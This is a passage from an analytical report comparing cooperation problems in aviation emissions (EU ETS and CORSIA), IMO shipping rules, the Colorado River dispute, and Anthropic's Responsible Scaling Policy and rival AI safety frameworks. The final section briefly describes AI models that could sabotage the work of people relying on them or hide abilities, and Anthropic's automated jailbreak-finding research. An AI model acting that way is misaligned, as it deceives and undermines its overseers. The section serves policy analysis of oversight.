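Even this restrained proposal met strong opposition. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although flights to the United States would not be charged. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) warned that the extension would undermine the only globally harmonised measure for these emissions. According to Brazzola, airlines until recently regarded CORSIA as inadequate. Their trade associations now ask governments to strengthen it, evidently to keep the ETS from covering long-haul flights. EasyJet and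 Ryanair, which had supported a wider ETS, now oppose it. Some EU governments also defend the present division, in which the ETS applies inside Europe and CORSIA outside, which a paper from the Council of the EU (2026) calls a "carefully calibrated balance".

A weak joint standard can therefore be used to argue against a stricter unilateral measure. ICAO treats CORSIA as a reason for the EU not to go further, whereas the Montreal Protocol expressly allowed its parties to adopt stricter measures than it required.

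The proposal contains another conditional offer. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA from what they owe under the ETS, and the Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme had worked well, the ETS would return to roughly its present scope, and if not, the Commission might extend the ETS to all departing flights. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree. In late November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee postponed its vote on the wider ETS reform to 7 December, and ministers hoped to settle their position on 11 December, according to *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje* in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update.

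### The IMO's Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of cutting the industry's emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules to meet that goal, called the Net-Zero Framework. The rules would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

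The framework would limit greenhouse gases per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, measured against a 2008 reference level. It has two targets, and both become stricter each year. In 2028, a ship at least 17 percent below the reference level would owe nothing. A ship that missed this target would pay $100 for each excess tonne of emissions up to a looser target of 4 percent below the reference level, and $380 for each tonne beyond that. A ship whose fuel was exactly at the reference level would therefore pay $2,820 for every 100 tonnes it emitted (13 tonnes at $100 and 4 at $380), or about $28 per tonne.

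The higher carbon price matters most for cleaner fuels. Sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore in October 2026, against $22.78 for ordinary fuel oil, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). Burning a gigajoule of fuel oil causes roughly 93 kilograms of emissions, so avoiding it would save a shipowner about $9 at the lower carbon price and $35 at the higher. Even if the methanol caused no emissions, only the $35 saving would cover the $25.69 difference in fuel cost. Most shipowners would probably switch just enough fuel to avoid the higher carbon price and pay the lower one on the rest.

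The vote in April 2025 was 63 to 16. Many countries abstained, and the United States, which had walked out of the talks, did not vote. The draft was already a compromise, because the Pacific islands had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. According to an analysis on the website Sea and Job, the draft and the IMO's existing efficiency rules would together cut emissions by about 10 percent from their 2008 level by 2030, while the IMO's goal was at least 20 percent.

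Formal adoption was due in October 2025. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, which required only a simple majority, while adoption would have required two-thirds of the votes cast. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had voted for the framework in April, voted to postpone. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained although the EU supported adoption.

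### The talks of late 2026

When the talks resumed in London, the members never voted on adoption. A week of preparatory negotiation in November ended without an agreed text, and the main committee's meeting then took up the day the IMO had reserved for the vote. The meeting closed on 4 December with an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single target would at first replace the two targets, then split in two at an unspecified later date. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund to help developing countries.

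Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind the investment idea. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how it would work and that small island states would be the last to benefit. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main arguments.

Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027. Any substantive change must circulate for six months before adoption, and the rules take effect 16 months after that, so they could not start before 2029. Ships would first have to comply in 2030.

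Accounts differ on how isolated the opponents were. The World Resources Institute blames "a handful of countries" in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, saw two groups of similar size in May. One included the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the other included the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia. The 57 votes for delay suggest that Schuler's account was more accurate, although some of those countries may have voted that way only to avoid American sanctions.

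Even after IMO members vote to adopt an amendment to the agency's pollution treaty, countries whose fleets make up half the world's tonnage can block it by objecting. Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's ships, backed the American effort to have other proposals considered.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had his own reason to avoid a vote: he thought that forcing a decision would make it harder for members to write guidelines and arrange inspections together afterwards, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. In practice, the IMO thus came close to requiring consensus, and the text moved towards what the least willing members would accept, much as Underdal's law predicts. Even so, the United States has not accepted a mandatory carbon price in return.

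### The EU's own shipping rules

The EU has charged for ships' emissions through the ETS since January 2024, whatever flag the ship flies. It counts all emissions from voyages between its own ports but only half of those from voyages to or from ports elsewhere, leaving the other half for the country at the far end to regulate. The charge covers 40 percent of the counted emissions for 2024, 70 percent for 2025 and all of them from 2026. Since January 2025, a second law, FuelEU Maritime, has also required ships to cut the greenhouse gas intensity of the energy they use, starting at 2 percent and reaching 80 percent in 2050.

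The ETS rule also guards against leakage. A container ship from Asia could stop just outside the EU so that only the short last leg counted. The EU therefore disregards stops at certain nearby ports that mainly transfer containers between ships, such as Tanger Med in Morocco.

At the allowance prices in Brazzola's paper, the half-charge comes to about €33 to €47 per tonne emitted on a voyage from Singapore to Rotterdam. That is not much more than the $28 per tonne that the Net-Zero Framework would cost in 2028, though FuelEU adds to the European total. So unlike CORSIA, the framework that the IMO approved in 2025 would have charged voyages worldwide a carbon price fairly close to the EU's.

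Foreign governments and shipowners objected to the EU rules, but no government seems to have forbidden its shipping companies to comply, as China did with its airlines. One reason may be that the EU charges for only half of a voyage. Another may be that shipowners can register a vessel under almost any flag, so governments have less of a stake in a ship than in a national airline.

### Pressure or provocation?

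The EU's market power may have forced the UN agencies to act. CORSIA came after the EU's aviation rule and the offer to suspend it. In March 2018 the EU wrote into law that either the IMO or the EU should act on shipping emissions from 2023, and a month later the IMO adopted its first climate strategy. The order of events proves little by itself, since the Pacific islands were also pressing the IMO.

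The behaviour of shipowners is better evidence. German owners supported the Net-Zero Framework because they already face similar rules in Europe that many competitors escape, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The International Chamber of Shipping, the industry's global association, wants IMO rules to replace regional carbon charges so that nobody pays twice. American CFC producers wanted a treaty for much the same reason. Airlines also ask for one global rule, but they can campaign for CORSIA, which already exists and is cheap, while shipowners have no weak global carbon price to fall back on.

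The opposite reading is that the EU united its opponents by trying to regulate within their jurisdiction. The aviation case supports this well. China, India, Russia and the United States agreed on little about climate policy in 2012, but they signed the same declaration against the EU. The EU still limits what it tries because of that opposition, as the 5,000-kilometre radius shows. In a letter published by AvioNews, an aviation industry alliance predicted an even stronger backlash this time if the EU extended the ETS beyond Europe.

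Shipping fits this reading less well. In 2025 the United States threatened countries that supported a global rule negotiated through the UN, and the main opponents in London were oil producers that reject a mandatory carbon price whoever sets it. The EU could not have avoided that fight by waiting for the IMO. Its own rules at least keep a price on some of the emissions while the talks go on. They also set a deadline for the IMO. If it has not adopted a global carbon price by 2028, the Commission must consider charging for more than half of the emissions on voyages to and from non-EU countries, which would bring the shipping rule closer to the aviation rule that foreign airlines' governments defeated in 2012.

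## The Colorado River: cuts by some states while seven cannot agree

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and north-western Mexico, and irrigates nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. People hold legal rights to more water than the river now carries. The states have spent about three years negotiating how much water each should give up. Three have offered large cuts, and the other four refuse any mandatory ones. Unlike the countries in the aviation and shipping talks, the states are under a federal government that can impose some cuts when they fail to agree.

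### Sharing a shrinking river

Western water managers measure water in acre-feet. An acre-foot, enough to cover an acre of land one foot deep, is about 326,000 gallons, or what three average households use in a year, according to Duhownik in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

In 1922 the seven states signed the Colorado River Compact, which split them into two groups. The Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) could each use 7.5 million acre-feet a year. Under a 1944 treaty the United States delivers another 1.5 million acre-feet a year to Mexico, and in a drought it may reduce that amount in similar proportion to cuts in its own use (Congressional Research Service, 2025). These claims add up to 16.5 million acre-feet a year.

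In 1922 the river seemed able to supply that much water. Between 1906 and 1921 it had carried about 18 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. But a drought began in 2000, and flows have since fallen by about 20 percent, as Snider (2026) reports in *The West’s moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River*. In most years since then, people have used more water than the river system took in.

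Water stored in two reservoirs made up the difference. Lake Powell collects the water leaving the Upper Basin, and Lake Mead, further downstream, supplies the Lower Basin and Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the federal Interior Department, runs both dams. In 2007 the department adopted guidelines, due to expire in 2026, on how much water to send from Powell to Mead and when the Lower Basin had to take less.

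### Promises with conditions attached

The reservoirs kept falling despite the 2007 guidelines, so in 2019 the states adopted drought contingency plans. The Lower Basin states promised in their plan to leave extra water in Lake Mead as its level dropped.

In Minute 323, a 2017 agreement under the 1944 treaty, Mexico had already committed to saving extra water, but only once the American states had adopted their own plan. This condition meant Mexico would not leave water in Lake Mead while American users carried on as before. It also gave the American states another reason to finish their plan, because doing so would bring in Mexican water as well as their own.

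The savings also depended on the level of Lake Mead. Mexico's began only when forecasters expected the lake to be at or below 1,090 feet above sea level at the start of a year. Governments probably find it easier to promise a cut they may never have to make. Anyone can check the lake's level, so neither country could easily deny that the time for cuts had come.

Both plans won agreement but did not save enough water. In 2022 Lake Powell fell so low that federal engineers feared Glen Canyon Dam, which forms it, might soon be unable to generate power or release enough water downstream. The Biden administration pressed the Lower Basin states into another deal in 2023. They agreed to conserve at least 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and Snider reports that the federal government set aside more than $1 billion to compensate water users. Because the Upper Basin was not part of it, the deal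 was a coalition standard, and it came with a large subsidy.

### Why the two basins disagree

The states also had to replace the 2007 guidelines. The Lower Basin offered to absorb the first 1.5 million acre-feet of the river's annual deficit, counting Mexico's contribution, and wanted all seven states to share any larger deficit. The table shows how the cuts would be divided in 2027 and 2028.

| | Normal share (acre-feet a year) | Cut | Cut as a percentage |
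|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27.1 |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 16.7 |
| Mexico | 1,500,000 | 250,000 | 16.7 |
| Total | 9,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 16.7 |

The Upper Basin refused to accept mandatory cuts in return. Its users mostly depend on each year's snowmelt, while those in the Lower Basin can draw on water stored in Lake Mead. In a dry year, Upper Basin officials cut off water to some farms and towns without compensation. Becky Mitchell, Colorado's commissioner, said her basin's states "already experience mandatory reductions", according to Colorado Politics' *Nevada sues Trump administration over Colorado River cuts* (2026). The Upper Basin also uses much less than the 7.5 million acre-feet the compact allows it.

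The Lower Basin's offer also looks less generous once evaporation is counted. The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) puts average losses at and below Lake Mead, from evaporation and other causes, at about 1.3 million acre-feet a year. The three states' cuts come to 1.25 million. On that view, the states would mainly be covering losses in their own part of the river, which they had long made up by draining the reservoirs, though the cuts would be just as hard on Phoenix.

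The Lower Basin's best argument rests on the compact, which says that the Upper Basin states must not cause the river's flow at Lee Ferry, just below Lake Powell, to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. That averages 7.5 million a year. If the Upper Basin also owes half of Mexico's water, the average rises to 8.25 million, close to the 8.23 million that Interior has long tried to release from Lake Powell each year. The Colorado River Board of California (2026) heard in March that planned releases would be 7.48 million or less for the fourth year out of five. Interior then cut the 2026 release to 6 million. Ten years at that rate would fall 15 million acre-feet short of the compact's figure, although the current ten-year total still includes larger releases from earlier years.

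Much depends on the meaning of "cause". If drought lowered the flow, the Upper Basin can argue that it has broken no promise. Arizona can reply that the compact guarantees an amount of water, and that the Upper Basin must use less when there is not enough for everyone.

Farmers in Upper Basin states such as Colorado suffer real cuts when their streams run dry, but those cuts leave no extra water in Lake Powell for the Lower Basin. In 1922, negotiators divided fixed quantities of a river that has since shrunk, and they did not clearly settle who should bear the loss.

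### The federal plan

The federal government gave the states until 14 February 2026 to agree, and they missed the deadline. That winter's snowpack was the lowest since records began in the 1930s. In response, the Interior Department ordered extra releases of up to 1 million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream of Lake Powell, and sent about 1.5 million acre-feet less than planned from Powell to Lake Mead.

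Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had convened all seven governors several times without success. In June the Bureau of Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states still could not agree, as Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*. Burgum approved the plan on 21 August.

Interior will write new operating rules within the plan's limits until 2036, probably every two years. The plan allows cuts to the Lower Basin of up to 3 million acre-feet a year. The Upper Basin faces only voluntary conservation targets totalling 200,000 acre-feet, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). One reason for the difference is that the Bureau of Reclamation controls deliveries from Lake Mead but has no comparable power to reduce water use in the Upper Basin.

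The first rules cover 2027 and 2028. The Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) adopts the Lower Basin's proposal for sharing cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Water users in the three states are also to conserve another 700,000 acre-feet in total between 2026 and 2028. Together, the cuts and conservation come to 3.2 million acre-feet. Arizona's mandatory cut is 48 percent larger than its previous one, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

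News reports give different dates for the end of the old agreements. Winslow (2026), in *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*, gives 1 October 2026, while the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* gives the end of the year. The dates probably differ because the new framework for operating the dams took effect on 1 October, but water deliveries to the Lower Basin follow the calendar year. The new cuts therefore begin on 1 January 2027.

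That division of the cuts applies only if the Lower Basin states sign an agreement to carry it out. If they do not, Burgum will set the amounts himself under existing law, which protects the oldest water rights first. California holds most of these rights. The heaviest cuts would fall on the Central Arizona Project, a 336-mile canal that carries water to Phoenix and Tucson. Duhownik reports that without the agreement, future federal cuts could take more than 77 percent of the canal's supply.

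The states would also lose a way of saving water for themselves. Under the existing rules, a water agency can leave conserved water in Lake Mead and withdraw it later, because other users agree not to claim it. The new guidelines would continue this system with some changes. If an agency saved 100 acre-feet in 2027, it would usually get credit for 90 and lose 3 percent of what remained each year to evaporation. But if the Lower Basin does not reach an agreement, agencies cannot create new credits after 2026, so an agency that used less water would have little assurance of getting it back.

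Nevada sued Interior on 24 August, three days after Burgum approved the plan. It claims that the department misread the law governing the river, failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives and misjudged the environmental effects. It wants the court to cancel both the ten-year framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028. In the worst case under the plan, Nevada could lose 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, or 71 percent, according to Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*. Its planned cut for 2027 and 2028 is 50,000 acre-feet, although some reports present the worst case as the cut it now faces.

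In October Arizona asked to join the case (Casanova 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). Its governor, Katie Hobbs, complained that Interior had not made the Upper Basin deliver the water it owes. So two of the three states are challenging the federal plan in court while trying to finish an agreement that would operate under it.

### The disagreement inside California

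The Lower Basin agreement then stalled because California had promised to save 440,000 acre-feet a year without settling who would save it. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had expected to provide half and hoped farm districts would provide the rest, but they did not accept its offer to pay them. Bill Hasencamp, who manages Metropolitan's Colorado River supply, said that California's river board "got ahead of its contractors", according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026).

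The most important of these farm districts is the Imperial Irrigation District, which uses more Colorado River water than any other district or city in the West and has some of the best-protected rights. In November Imperial continued a programme that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026, and one of its officials called this a significant contribution with or without a three-state agreement. Imperial was willing to act alone but did not commit to the joint plan, perhaps because it was reluctant to turn savings it controlled into an obligation to other states.

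The three states sent Interior a draft in late November. It still includes all of California's promised savings, although Imperial is not taking part and Metropolitan's board has not agreed to make up the difference, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). Arizona's legislature must also approve the agreement. Tom Buschatzke, the state's chief water negotiator, thinks the states could settle the remaining details after 1 January if everyone has agreed in principle by then.

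### What the Lower Basin's cuts achieved

The cuts have not refilled the reservoirs. When Burgum approved the federal plan, Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Powell began to fill in 1963. They would presumably have held even less without the earlier savings. The Lower Basin is supposed to save 3.2 million acre-feet by the end of 2028, about a quarter of what was left.

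Even that may not be enough to raise Lake Mead. When Lake Powell is very low, the new guidelines generally call for releases of 6 to 7 million acre-feet a year. Mead would receive 1.23 to 2.23 million acre-feet less than under the usual target of 8.23 million. The mandatory cuts in the Lower Basin and Mexico would save 1.5 million acre-feet a year, so they might do little more than offset the smaller releases.

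The cuts also did not persuade the Upper Basin to match them. Its river commission called the federal plan a constructive step, while JB Hamby, California's negotiator, complained that three states could not carry the responsibility of all seven. From the Lower Basin's point of view, the Upper Basin is free riding.

Since the 1990s, Arizona has stored spare river water underground. Some officials feared that if the state used it to get through a shortage, other states and the federal government would conclude that Arizona could survive larger cuts, according to KJZZ's *To deal with Colorado River cuts, some Arizona utilities will get water* (2026). Hoel raised a similar concern about early pollution cuts. Arizona's water managers eventually decided to offer some of the stored water anyway. Under a new scheme, utilities could leave up to 71,703 acre-feet in Lake Mead over 2026 and 2027 and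 draw the same amount from underground. That is only about a tenth of the extra 700,000 acre-feet the three states are trying to save.

There is no clear evidence that these savings weakened Arizona's position. The Upper Basin was already refusing mandatory cuts. Interior also specified in the new guidelines that they set no precedent for future operations. This gives the Lower Basin some protection against its present cuts becoming the starting point for the next ones. The Montreal Protocol gave no comparable protection to countries that had banned CFC aerosols early.

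The cuts have built more goodwill within the Lower Basin. California and Nevada agreed to take on cuts that would otherwise have fallen on Arizona, and Arizona's negotiators publicly thanked them. California is able to help partly because its southern cities also receive water from the Sierra Nevada. It may also want a favour from Arizona later, as the reporter Alex Hager suggested in KJZZ's *Arizona is waiting for answers about its water future* (2026). Agencies that have to plan ahead also benefit from a predictable supply, even for two years.

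On 2 September, twelve days after Interior announced the American cuts, Mexico also agreed to take less water, in another agreement with the United States called Minute 334. According to Aquafornia's *US strikes Colorado River deal with Mexico* (2026), Mexico will take 250,000 acre-feet less in each of 2027 and 2028, although the amount could change with forecasts for Lake Mead. That is one-sixth of its normal supply, the same proportion as the Lower Basin's cut. Mexico, whose treaty already linked its deliveries to American cuts, therefore followed the Lower Basin's example, but the four states upstream, which had no such link, did not.

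### Did the prospect of a federal decision help?

The prospect of a government imposing a settlement should make negotiators more willing to compromise, provided they all expect to do worse under it than under a deal of their own. On the Colorado, some negotiators expected to do much worse under an imposed settlement than others did.

The prospect of federal cuts encouraged Arizona and Nevada to settle. If Interior divided the shortage according to existing rights, the Central Arizona Project could lose most of its water. The three Lower Basin states proposed their own division to avoid that result. The Biden administration had also used pressure and money to get a Lower Basin deal in 2023.

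The states had another reason to avoid leaving decisions to the federal government. Late in the process, Interior sought control of some of the water, which alarmed state negotiators. The new guidelines create a federal pool of up to 450,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead, mainly to meet obligations to Native American tribes. Some tribes may have needed that protection, but the states could not assume that Interior would be neutral.

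The Upper Basin had much less to fear, because without an agreement it faced voluntary targets, whereas almost any agreement acceptable to the Lower Basin would have required more. Interior could release water from Flaming Gorge and other federal reservoirs upstream, but this did not force Upper Basin farms and cities to use less. These four states stood to lose less by waiting for a federal decision than by compromising. The same was probably true of Imperial, whose strong rights protected it from the first cuts.

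Burgum also weakened the threat by repeatedly saying he preferred that the states find their own solution. The plan lets them replace the federal rules with an agreement at any time, so states that prefer the present rules lose little by continuing to talk.

But the limits of federal power cannot fully explain the deadlock. Interior had much the same powers in 2007 and 2019, when the states did agree. The reservoirs held more water then, so the states could put off the hardest cuts. By 2026 little stored water was left, and each state's gain came more directly at another's expense.

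In November, five of the seven states elected new governors. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, who was not up for election, said he did not expect this to change much and there was no news from the talks, according to HeadTopics' *5 states in Colorado River Basin elect new governors*. Interior must start preparing the next set of rules by 1 October 2027.

The courts may do more to change the Upper Basin's incentives. If judges accept Arizona's reading of the compact, the four Upper Basin states might have to cut their use whether or not they agree. If judges reject it, the Lower Basin will lose its best argument for making them share the cuts. Both basins therefore risk losing a great deal in court, which gives the Upper Basin a reason to settle that the federal plan did not.

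## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the safety frameworks that followed it

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework links dangerous capabilities of a developer's models to the safeguards the developer will apply. Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others later published their own frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop, arguing that one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

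### The first version

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need matching safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

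Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. To leave a safety margin, it aimed for tests that would give warning of dangers that might appear with up to six times more effective compute. A model that passed at 100 units should therefore have been safe up to 600, and the next test was due by 400.

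In the original wording of Anthropic's policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not followed every detail of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of others and, in one area, not designed its tests around the sixfold buffer. It judged the resulting risk minimal. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, it extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with the main promise,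 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The most visible addition was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build them and that it could afford them without outside help.

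### How other developers responded

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged both. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because METR (an organisation that tests AI models, then called ARC Evals) was also promoting such policies in autumn 2023, and the British government was asking companies to publish theirs.

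The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 all promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

Not every signatory published a framework. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. Longterm Wiki, an online reference with no named authors, gives 20 for the same month, but that is probably the number of companies that had signed the commitments by then.

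The frameworks divide up the dangers in different ways. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High on any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for particular dangers and recommends a level of security against model theft for each, with separate measures for release.

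SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered its grade for Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision, according to Longterm Wiki. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. All five had published a framework or a draft of one by then, so publication was evidently a poor guide to quality.

### The rewrite of February 2026

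On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It has amended the policy four times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises both the plans and the recommendations for the four capabilities the policy covers.

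| What models could do | What Anthropic plans regardless of others | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security against theft |
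| Sabotage the work of people who rely on them heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue a list of security, monitoring and testing goals, and publish reports on them with outside review | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

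Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new kinds of weapons, and it says it cannot guarantee the safety of automated research by acting alone. Its plans therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations where the models would be most dangerous.

The recommendations mostly ask for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, whereas the earlier policy listed required controls. This lets developers adapt as they learn more, but Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about whether an argument is strong enough. It would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually, through regulation or, until then, through auditors and standards bodies.

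#### Public goals

The new policy also requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals just because it cannot reach them.

Judging by its own list of updates, Anthropic's record up to October 2026 is mixed. It met one goal more than two months early, which was to develop a method of finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into giving forbidden answers) that would outdo the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two for each, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months.

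Anthropic also delayed or dropped other goals. It moved a deadline for experimental security research from May to September 2026 because it wanted the staff for more general security work. It then declared the goal broadly achieved, although it had done little of the physical security work that should have accompanied it. It also retired its main alignment goal, which concerned whether its models behave as it intends, and admitted that it had not challenged its own safety arguments as extensively as it had planned. Outsiders can easily see these changes, but because the goals are not binding, the changes are not breaches and have few consequences for Anthropic.

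#### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, including some it uses only internally. In the report, it must explain how much risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends its own conduct partly by pointing to rivals' models, it must compare their safeguards with its own. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

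Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about sabotage risk on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways these claims could be wrong and includes Claude's review of the argument. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method of one such report but agreed that the risk was low.

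Anthropic must arrange an outside review at least when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request one. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and receives a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. However, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, so a hostile review could embarrass the company without preventing a release.

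#### When is a model highly capable?

A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set two alternative tests. A model qualified if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress became twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of the automation. If the industry would normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

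In version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half that pace, but AI assistance restored it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the assistance, which could meet the April test. It would fail the July test because it would be no faster than the earlier best.

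Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. This definition is reasonable, but it may postpone the point at which outside review becomes compulsory and most of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply. That point may still be close, since Anthropic said in its roadmap that its systems might fully automate such research as soon as early 2027.

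### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three conditional commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it keeps a significant lead |
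| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

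When Anthropic is in the lead, the length of the delay depends on how far ahead it is. The policy does not say how large a lead must be to count as significant. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and regarded anything over three months as significant, it could have to wait up to about five months. After that, it could proceed even if it still lacked a strong safety argument.

The commitments leave out an important case. If Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and only one rival is careful, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic had this case in mind when it rewrote the policy. In version 3.1 it added that it might also pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

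If every developer promised only to match careful competitors, nobody would have to be careful first. As in the assurance game with five developers, either all of them or none of them could be cautious without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about its competitors' safety, but it may rarely have such evidence about models they use internally.

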